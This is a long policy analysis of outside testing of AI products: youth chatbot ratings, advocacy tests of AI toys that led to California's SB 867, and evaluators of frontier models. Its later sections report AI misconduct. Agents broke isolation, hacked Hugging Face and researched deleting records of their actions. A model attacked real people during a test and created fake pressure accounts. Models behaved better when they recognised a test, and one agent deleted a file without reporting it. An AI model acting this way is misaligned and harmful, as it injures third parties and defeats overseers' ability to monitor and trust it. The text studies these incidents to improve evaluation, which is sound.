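In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026) asked Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, about the conflict of interest. Reed answered that companies "yell" at Common Sense Media all the time about their ratings, and that people could judge the institute by its rigour.

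The rating of ChatGPT for Teens is the best evidence for him so far. Five months after the launch, the institute gave its worst rating to the main product of a company whose foundation helps to fund it, so it would be hard to argue that the money had bought a lenient result. Common Sense Media's earlier ratings are less informative. It had rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk, ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini for schools high risks, and xAI's Grok unacceptable. Funders' products did slightly better on average, but four ratings are far too few to show favouritism, and Claude may have been safer.

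The safeguards leave two problems. The institute does not publish how much each funder gives, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on any one of them. Funders also have no formal say over which products it tests first, but staff know who the funders are and may be influenced by that. The institute could reduce both problems by publishing the amounts, accepting only multi-year grants and setting its test schedule in advance.

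The institute also has a bias toward harsh ratings. Reed told Hendrix that it would leave advocacy to Common Sense Media, yet its report on ChatGPT for Teens called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product, which is advocacy in the ordinary sense. Its parent organisation also wants strict laws, and alarming results help to get them passed. A harsh rating is therefore good evidence that the funders do not control the institute, but not that the rating is accurate. Another laboratory would need to repeat the tests to check that.

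Duffy points out in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that AI models often change every week or month, unlike most physical products. The institute plans to turn its experts' tests into automated ones that it can repeat after each update. Automation should make the results more consistent, but it also makes it easier for companies to design their products around the tests. The institute warns that a company can improve its benchmark score without removing the harm.

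### Pressure on the testers

Groups that test online platforms also face pressure from companies and governments. In July 2023 X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over the group's reports that hate speech was spreading on the network. X said the group had broken the network's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and blamed it for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

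Suzuki had to prove actual malice because it sued over what Consumers Union had published. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it had gathered its data, so X did not have to show that the group's reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. Companies could try the same approach against chatbot testers, who also agree to terms of service when they open an account.

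In December 2025, four months after *Fake Friend* appeared, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and a permanent US resident. He sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The department's complaint was about social media, not chatbots, but a group that works on both cannot easily keep the risks of one from affecting the other.

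The 42 attorneys general had asked AI companies to let independent testers examine their systems before release "without retaliation" and publish without the company's approval. SB 1119 does not require companies to allow either. It lets outsiders report a chatbot's failures to the company, and consumers will be able to complain to the attorney general by 2028, but it does not stop a company from suing testers over how they found those failures.

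## AI toys: from a test of three toys to a California law, 2025 to 2026

On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed both Adam's Law and SB 867. SB 867 bans the sale in California of toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots, from January 2027 until 2031. Legislators barely mentioned advocacy groups' tests when considering Adam's Law, but they quoted one at length when considering SB 867. Most of the quoted material came from testing a single model of teddy bear.

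### The test of November 2025

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund first included chatbot toys in its annual toy survey in November 2025. Murray and colleagues bought four: a stuffed rocket called Grok from the company Curio (no relation to xAI's chatbot), a teddy bear called Kumma from FoloToy, a wheeled robot called Miko 3, and Robot MINI. They could not fully test Robot MINI because it kept losing its internet connection. The other three use commercial language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to answer whatever a child says.

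The researchers examined unsuitable content, features that keep a child playing, privacy and parental controls. They asked the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills, plastic bags, sex, drugs and violence, with the user's age set to five on Grok and Miko 3. Kumma had no age setting. Some conversations were brief, but others lasted from ten minutes to an hour because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on.

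| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $99 | $199 | $99 |
| Maker's age range | 3 to 12 | 5 to 10 | None given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Mature topics, early in a conversation | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
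| Mature topics, later in a conversation | Kept to clear limits | Forgot earlier questions, so had no long conversations | Discussed sex explicitly |
| Microphone | Recorded whenever the toy was on | Recorded after a wake phrase | Recorded only while someone held a button |

Of the three toys, Kumma did worst on content and best on listening. In the long conversations, when a researcher mentioned a sexual topic, the bear went into detail and then introduced further topics the researcher had not raised. Murray and colleagues conceded that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. They also warned that the toys' answers varied and that the published ones were "simply a sample".

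Some of the less publicised results are harder to dispute because no one could blame them on leading questions. Miko's app for parents showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. The researchers also paid for a subscription and set a daily limit of 30 minutes, but the robot kept running because the limit applied only to part of the phone app.

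### How the test reached the legislature

FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys within days. OpenAI, whose model Kumma used by default, suspended FoloToy's access for breaking OpenAI's policies. In a December follow-up, PIRG reported that another company's toy, a talking bunny from Alilo sold for children as young as three, also gave sexually explicit answers. Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

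In a second follow-up, in March 2026, PIRG looked at how the models get into toys. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT. PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbot in 15 minutes, and found that the big AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. This helps explain why one toy after another failed. OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it lets toy makers put its models in products for three-year-olds. It told PIRG that its policies require those makers to keep minors safe and that it gives them tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether the makers had to use the tools.

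Senator Steve Padilla, who had also written SB 243, introduced SB 867 in January 2026. In April, California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026) printed a letter of support from CALPIRG, PIRG's California branch. In it, CALPIRG said that all three toys "would tell a child where to find dangerous objects, including knives and matches". PIRG's own table shows that only Kumma said where to find knives, and that Grok did not give the location of either knives or matches. Outside PIRG's test, an acquaintance of a *New York Times* reporter had got such answers from another Curio toy by pressing it harder.

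The Assembly's June analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), introduced new errors. It quoted Kumma's instructions for striking a match and said the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers had switched it to a model from the French company Mistral before it gave those instructions. The analysis also said that Kumma "reliably" located dangerous objects, whereas PIRG had stressed how much the answers varied. The bear's sexual conversations happened on the OpenAI model, so the main finding stands. But the claims got stronger and lost caveats at each step from the report to the letter to the analysis.

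The committee also described the suicides of Adam Raine and of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot. California's paediatricians wrote that children may become emotionally dependent on software that imitates friendship. The bill's sponsor, Children Now, cited research in which young children attributed human knowledge and intentions to talking software. All of this evidence concerned chatbots or voice assistants in general. The committee gave no example of a child harmed by an AI toy, and its main evidence about the toys themselves was PIRG's test.

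The test therefore influenced this law more clearly than the chatbot tests influenced Adam's Law. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) also published a letter to the Federal Trade Commission repeating the test's findings on knives, matches and sexual conversations. Even so, the California bill might have struggled without the teenagers' deaths, which had already convinced legislators that companion chatbots were dangerous. The state Senate passed it by 39 votes to none and the Assembly by 74 to 1.

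### Does a ban follow from three toys?

The bill's opponents objected to its scope and liability rules. The Civil Justice Association of California, which lobbies to limit lawsuits, argued that the definition of a toy was too broad and might cover products with AI features that were not mainly toys. It also expected unclear rules to lead to more lawsuits. Under the bill, an injured person could claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy.

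The objection to the definition had some merit, because the bill then covered anything designed for play by people under 18, and a product for a 17-year-old may be closer to a gadget than a toy. Lowering the age to 16 helped a little. Existing law also exempts voice assistants and video-game characters that talk only about the game. But a narrow definition may let sellers avoid the law by claiming that a toy is for older buyers. Campaigners later found many Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

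The retailers' request was reasonable for a small shop that cannot inspect the software in every toy it sells. It was less reasonable for a large online marketplace, which can ask each seller whether a toy contains a chatbot but might have a reason not to ask if the request were granted.

The Toy Association, the industry trade group, notes that every toy sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards. Joan Lawrence, a senior vice president there, told PIRG that buying from reputable brands and retailers gives more assurance that a toy complies. Her advice was about toys in general, and it is sound for lead paint or loose batteries. It helps much less with chatbots, because the standards PIRG lists cover hazards such as sharp edges and toxic chemicals, not what a toy says. For example, Walmart and Target sold the Miko 3, which told researchers posing as a five-year-old where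 to look for matches.

Testing three toys is enough to prove that the danger exists. One Kumma bear can represent every other Kumma with the same model and settings, much as one Cayla doll could represent all the others. But a test of three toys reveals very little about the market, which by PIRG's account includes more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone. Even if PIRG had chosen the toys at random, finding one sexually explicit toy out of three would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 91%. A January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media is a little more informative about how often such toys fail. It found more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). That figure is a share of answers to testers' questions, not of what children hear.

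Taken alone, PIRG's results support a compulsory safety test better than a ban. Grok and Miko 3 refused to answer most of the dangerous questions, which suggests that makers can build much safer toys than Kumma. The case for a ban depends more on how a toy that presents itself as a best friend affects a three-year-old over several years, which nobody has tested. Miko 3, for example, sometimes told researchers that it would be sad if they left. Measuring the long-term effect of such remarks would take years, and a four-year pause gives researchers and regulators some time to study it.

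The pause has a downside. The National (2025) reports that PIRG itself saw potential for chatbots to give children personal help with learning, and cited research in which chatbots improved children's language skills. But researchers have called for systems designed for particular lessons, and the toys on sale mostly use general-purpose models. Californian children probably lose little from the ban at present, but they could lose more if it discourages companies from developing better toys.

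The law also fits awkwardly with Adam's Law. From July 2027, a 12-year-old in California will by default be able to use a companion chatbot on a tablet for up to two hours a day, but shops won't be allowed to sell the child a robot containing the same chatbot. The difference makes sense for toddlers, who are given toys but don't usually open chatbot accounts, but it is hard to justify for a 15-year-old. New York's version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 24 November 2026, avoids most of this problem by covering only toys for children of 12 and under, though its ban lasts five years.

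### The retest

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 survey, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The table compares the results for toys PIRG had also tested in 2025.

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Discussed sex explicitly in long conversations | Cut off unsuitable talk, even in longer conversations |
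| Alilo's bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers | Did so again, and said where to find knives and bleach |
| Miko 3 | Sometimes protested when the user wanted to leave | Protested less; owners could turn the chatbot off |
| Grok | Listened whenever it was on | Still did |

A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs, which was not in the 2025 survey, gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. Like Alilo's bunny, it gave sexually explicit answers, and both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations continued. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while it was in "Minor Mode", which the company says prevents new photos.

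Kumma may have improved because FoloToy designed it to pass PIRG's test. PIRG had published long extracts from the bear's conversations, so FoloToy knew which subjects to block. The company probably did more than block a few words, since the bear held up in longer conversations, where it had failed the year before. But the retest covered much the same subjects. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News tried different subjects and found that another company's toy, a plush cat, would describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. A filter built to stop talk of sex and knives could easily miss a question about a massacre. To find out whether Kumma is safer in general, a different tester would have to ask it about subjects that PIRG left out.

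Some changes are easier to judge, such as an off switch for Miko's chatbot, which is an improvement in any test because it works whatever the child asks. Miko now also defends itself with PIRG's results, saying in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) that the 2026 survey had named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards. A good result that a company can advertise gives its rivals a reason to improve, as a five-star crash rating does.

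Alilo failed PIRG's test despite having a year's notice of what PIRG would ask. Curio kept its constantly listening microphone after PIRG criticised it. These cases are the best argument against relying on publicity alone, because both companies knew of bad results and did not fix the problems.

### The retailers

Shops acted before the California ban began. By 21 November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). Two days later, more than 155 organisations and experts, led by the American children's group Fairplay and two others, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all AI toys for under-16s. Their letter said such products "should be shown to be safe before they reach children" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys*). One of the groups, Alliance 4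 Children, had complained about a plush bunny that Amazon removed but that was back on sale from a different seller 48 hours later.

Amazon and eBay at first gave general replies about following the law and reviewing their policies. By 2 December Amazon had removed most children's AI toys from its American and Canadian sites, and it said brands must get its approval before selling them. eBay went further on 4 December and removed AI toys from all its marketplaces, according to Fairplay's announcement, *Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026). Amazon had been much slower to act on the Cayla doll, which it kept on sale in 2017 despite repeated requests from campaigners (Consumer Federation of America, 2017).

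Fairplay credited the letter, but state laws also gave Amazon reason to act. It would have had to stop selling many of these toys in California on 1 January and in New York on 22 February. Hochul had signed the New York law the day after the letter came out. State laws can't explain why Amazon included Canada or why eBay's ban is worldwide. The campaign probably brought the removals forward to before Christmas and extended them to places with no such law.

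The coalition wants the toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe. But a toy that got through 300 long conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a child who had one such conversation a day could meet three or four failures a year. The true number should be lower, because children would raise forbidden subjects less often than testers do. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the 300 conversations would take 100 to 150 hours, which even a small group could manage for a few toys. Somebody would first have to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable, and then repeat the test whenever the maker changed the model.

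Families who already own the toys have had less help. Brinsa reports in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* that the coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds, but neither company's public statement mentioned doing so. Both companies have records of who bought each toy, so they could contact buyers without registration cards like those that now come with cribs. A maker that controls the chatbot's servers could also switch the chatbot off.

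## Outside evaluation of the most capable AI models, 2023 to 2026

PIRG could buy a talking bear but not examine the language model that produced its answers. The companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, largely decide what outsiders may see of them. Since 2023, government institutes, non-profit laboratories, security firms and campaign groups have begun evaluating these models or their makers. Few of these evaluators both test and campaign, as Consumer Reports does.

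### Who tests and who pays

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as part of a government department. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, this testing has revealed safety problems that developers then fixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage.

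Developers mostly cooperate with outside evaluations voluntarily, but governments can pressure them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it.

METR and Apollo Research are private evaluators that work with developers' consent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of one such investigation. Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI, studying how the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the date range for the investigation and could redact the report. METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed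 nothing important to its conclusions.

Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. It had not yet carried out any paid evaluations.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it examines | Advocacy tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
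| AISI | British taxpayers | Models, some before release | No, it belongs to a government |
| METR | Donors, with free credits from developers | Models, and incidents inside companies | No, it needs developers' consent for much of its work |
| Transluce | Donors, including developers' employees | Models and incidents | No, it mainly does research |
| Gray Swan | Its own security business | Mostly released models | No, it tests but does not campaign for rules |
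| Future of Life Institute | Donors | Companies' safety practices | Partly, it campaigns but grades companies instead of testing products |
| SaferAI | Charitable funders | Companies' safety documents | Partly, for the same reason |

The closest match to Consumer Reports is the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose parent organisation campaigns for laws, but it concentrates on children.

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

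OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, cheated in 1.1% of runs, but its gap with Astra is weak evidence of a real difference because repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike. Gray Swan also has a business interest in the subject. One of its benchmarks includes a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be rating its own product.

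### How a company scorecard works

Some groups grade the companies instead of testing their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the documents in which 12 developers explain how they will prevent catastrophes. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has said how much risk it will accept.

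Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the document covers it. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic's overall score is therefore

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34%

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
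|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The ranking depends on the weights. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. The last row depends less on the weights. It shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. A developer can't easily call any of these commitments impossible if a rival has already made it.

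Grading a safety document is more like rating a carmaker's engineering manual than crash-testing its car. A company may do more than it promises, or less. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company can also score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Meta's safety document narrowly outscored Google DeepMind's because its commitments were firmer, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered what companies did, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

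Developers' published frameworks still matter because California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. A company can reduce that risk by promising less, but a scorecard that penalises vague promises gives it a reason to be specific.

Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a critic can check any of them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They were right to disclose this, but someone else should have graded G42.

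The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader in scope, and the institute promotes it on the same website as its campaigns. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first, but the industry did badly on existential threats, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

Anthropic's first place means only that the experts preferred it to the other eight companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that they also criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

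### Why a model is harder to test than a car

A tester who buys a car can keep it, and can crash an identical one next year. Most outsiders test a frontier model by sending questions to the developer's computers and reading the answers, which evaluators call *black-box access*. The developer can change the model or its filters at any time, so a second tester may not be able to repeat the first one's tests. Models with published weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are an exception, because a tester can download a copy and keep it.

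Answers from black-box tests can also be hard to interpret. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may have blocked the answer. To find out which, evaluators need a version with most of the safeguards removed, which few developers will give to outsiders.

Testing the public service cannot reveal some dangers, because a developer may use a model only inside the company or give a less restricted version to chosen customers. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated were running in the company's own tests, so nobody could have discovered what they did by questioning ChatGPT. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

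Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to see confidential records, interview staff and examine how companies use models internally, under rules that governments oversee. They propose four levels of assurance:

1. The best of current practice, which still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor.
2. More confidential information and a wider look at the company, which they recommend soon for the leading developers.
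3. Deeper checks that take less on trust, which are not yet feasible.
4. Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company, also not yet feasible.

"Frontier AI Auditing", a 2026 paper, argues that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food or consumer products. Dairies test raw milk, factories test it again when it arrives, and regulators take samples along the way, so one group may catch what another missed. When a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, thousands of babies needed hospital treatment, and shoppers distrusted other companies' milk for at least a decade. A careless AI developer could likewise damage trust in its careful rivals, which gives those rivals a reason to support inspection.

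The comparison is a good argument for testing at several stages, but food inspectors also have a century of research on what to look for, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet. Some of the paper's co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which might win auditing work if companies adopted the proposal.

### Models that recognise a test

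In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off some safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

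*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

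Such reasoning lets a developer excuse a bad result by saying that the model thought nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence anyway. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better than usual. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) compared how often models cheated with and without a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. The result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covered one test environment. If the pattern holds more widely, a test that a model recognises could understate its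 cheating by a factor of about five.

Developers have started to measure how often models act differently because they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice it made. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

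Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

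A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write a defeat device. For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is the record of people's everyday use of a model, which the developer holds.

### Finding neglected harms

Advocacy groups could help by finding the many harms that developers neglect, testing released products, checking the auditors, and pressing for access and disclosure. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant nothing on the subject, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the evaluation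 properly.

The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. This gap exaggerates the difference in diligence, because the researchers searched for outside work on each subject, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. The trend within developers' own reports is more informative. Their average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The 2022 figure covers only four models, but individual companies also reported less over time.

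One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier models, do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI, although Adam's Law now covers some of them for children. A group that takes complaints from families may notice such a harm well before a company has a commercial reason to measure it.

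Outside evaluators also miss things. They mostly study popular American and Chinese models, so people who use less famous ones get less protection. A campaign group may also prefer to study harms that will attract press coverage. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders had published almost nothing on them either. Testing a chatbot won't reveal what its maker pays moderators. A group could interview the moderators instead, which would take more time but less technical skill.

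### Testing released products

An advocacy group can test a released chatbot without the maker's consent, using the version and safeguards that customers get. Such tests may also be harder for the model to detect. It might identify a standard benchmark from its format, but a tester posing as a teenager on an ordinary account looks much like any other customer. This is an advantage over laboratory testing, though nobody has shown that it stops models from detecting tests.

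Volunteers can also do a great deal of testing. Gray Swan pays prizes to people who get past models' safeguards, and its November 2026 contest drew 4,508 entrants. Of their 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% succeeded. The most resistant model gave way in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of breaking it within about 230 tries:

(1 − 0.003)^230 ≈ 0.50

In practice, attempts are not independent, because success depends on the tester's skill. Almost three-quarters of the entrants never got past any model's safeguards. A small group may therefore fail to break a chatbot because its members lack skill.

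Skill matters even more in testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The tester may need a version of the model without safeguards, specialists who can judge whether the answers would work, and computers that nothing can escape from. Even AISI, which has specialist staff, discovered the July incident only when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

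Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which its models got into real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. An advocacy group with a small budget would probably make this kind of mistake more often.

Testers of AI models also can't always publish their methods. Valisure's critics could find the flaw in its ranitidine tests because the company had described its procedure, but a tester who finds a way to get weapons advice from a model can't responsibly publish it. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private, which also keeps them out of models' training data, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are fair.

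Tests of the most dangerous abilities are therefore better left to government institutes and a few specialist laboratories. An advocacy group can still check whether a product refuses plainly dangerous requests, and report a failure privately to the maker before publishing. Such a check would show whether a safeguard the company advertises works for an ordinary customer, though not how much harm the model could do.

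### Checking the auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation that Transluce follows. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs with a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret, and it can't stop evaluators from worrying that they won't be invited back after a harsh report.

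These criticisms of the rules are fair, but they don't show that any particular report was wrong. METR's findings about OpenAI were unflattering. METR described the attack and also reported that the agents had researched how to forge or delete records of their own actions. Transluce's donors may also want tough evaluations, since people who work on AI can worry about it. But a donor with Anthropic shares loses money if bad publicity hurts the company, so readers need to know about the shares as well as the donation.

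Campaigners can do much of this work from public documents. They can ask who chose the scope of an audit, what the developer removed and whether it fixed the problems. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack, so a watchdog could follow those up.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers begin. Anthropic had searched its records and found three of the four cases in which its models reached real systems. While collecting material to share with METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, which led it to the fourth.

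A campaign group can embarrass an auditor but can't force it to hand over its working papers. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. It would have more power than a campaign group, but it doesn't exist yet and would itself need oversight.

Strict rules on independence can also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them, because they have worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction, which seems better than a permanent ban.

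### Pressing for access and disclosure

Most of these problems would shrink if outsiders had a right to test models and get more information about them. One proposal is a *safe harbour*, which would legally protect people who test in good faith. A company's terms of service may forbid bypassing its safeguards, and X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate showed that a company can sue over how a group gathered its evidence.

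Brundage and colleagues want both governments and developers to offer safe harbours, but only to people who follow established practices. Conditions are necessary because a criminal trying to get past a safeguard behaves much like a researcher testing it. The conditions might include telling the company about a flaw first and leaving other users' data alone. A safe harbour would also have to stop companies from closing testers' accounts, since protection from lawsuits is little use to testers who have lost access to the model. It would still not give them access to models that a company uses only internally.

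Wider access requires other laws. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that Europe's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from large online platforms. The AI Act gives researchers and campaign groups no similar right. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, campaign groups and journalists to have access.

They also reserve the term "third-party audit" for work by people who have no contract with the developer. They warn that paid contractors may produce "audit washing", meaning reports that mainly serve the client. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's voluntary approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will amount to meaningful oversight.

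Developers have some legitimate reasons to resist giving outsiders access, because every additional person who sees a model's weights or security arrangements adds to the risk of a leak. But a campaign group rarely needs the weights. For most of its work, it would only need to know which version it had tested, when the developer last changed the model and how many serious complaints users had made.

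Pressing for disclosure takes less technical skill than testing for weapons risks, and campaigners have succeeded at it before. California's AB 899 made baby food companies publish test results that outsiders can check by buying and testing the same food. A model's energy use or its moderators' pay would be harder to verify because the evidence stays inside the company, so a disclosure law for AI would also need auditors.

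Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps may encourage companies to comply only superficially, and that reporting rules can burden small developers most. Standard forms would reduce both problems, and legislators could exempt the smallest companies. Legislators could also protect companies that report their own problems honestly. Without that protection, AI companies may have the same incentive to withhold their records that the House inquiry gave baby food makers.
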